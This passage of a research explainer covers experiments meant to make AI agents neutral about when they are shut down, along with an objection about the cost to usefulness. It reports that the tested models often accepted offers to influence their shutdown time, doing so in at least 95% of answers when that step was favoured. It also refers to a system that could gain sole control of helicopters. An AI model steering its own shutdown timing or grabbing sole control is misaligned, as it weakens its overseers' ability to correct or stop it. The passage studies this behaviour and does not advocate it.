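The method clearly changed the models' choices, but on the main test all four still accepted about two-thirds of the offers or more. General randomness doesn't fully explain the change, because two models' acceptance fell below 50% in the low-gain test, and randomness would not push it that low. When influencing the shutdown time improved the work at one shutdown time and didn't harm it at the other, the models chose to influence it in at least 95% of answers. The theory permits this, since it only rules out accepting a worse result to change the timing. Like the system that could gain sole control of the helicopters, such an agent has no reason to avoid a step that every comparison favours.

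Thorstad objects that the method can greatly reduce performance, because working for longer is often worthwhile. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while one that always chooses the long run collects 100. Both agents get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues accept that this differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. Thornley argues that an agent that merely refuses to make sacrifices to change its shutdown time can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but the team has yet to test this.
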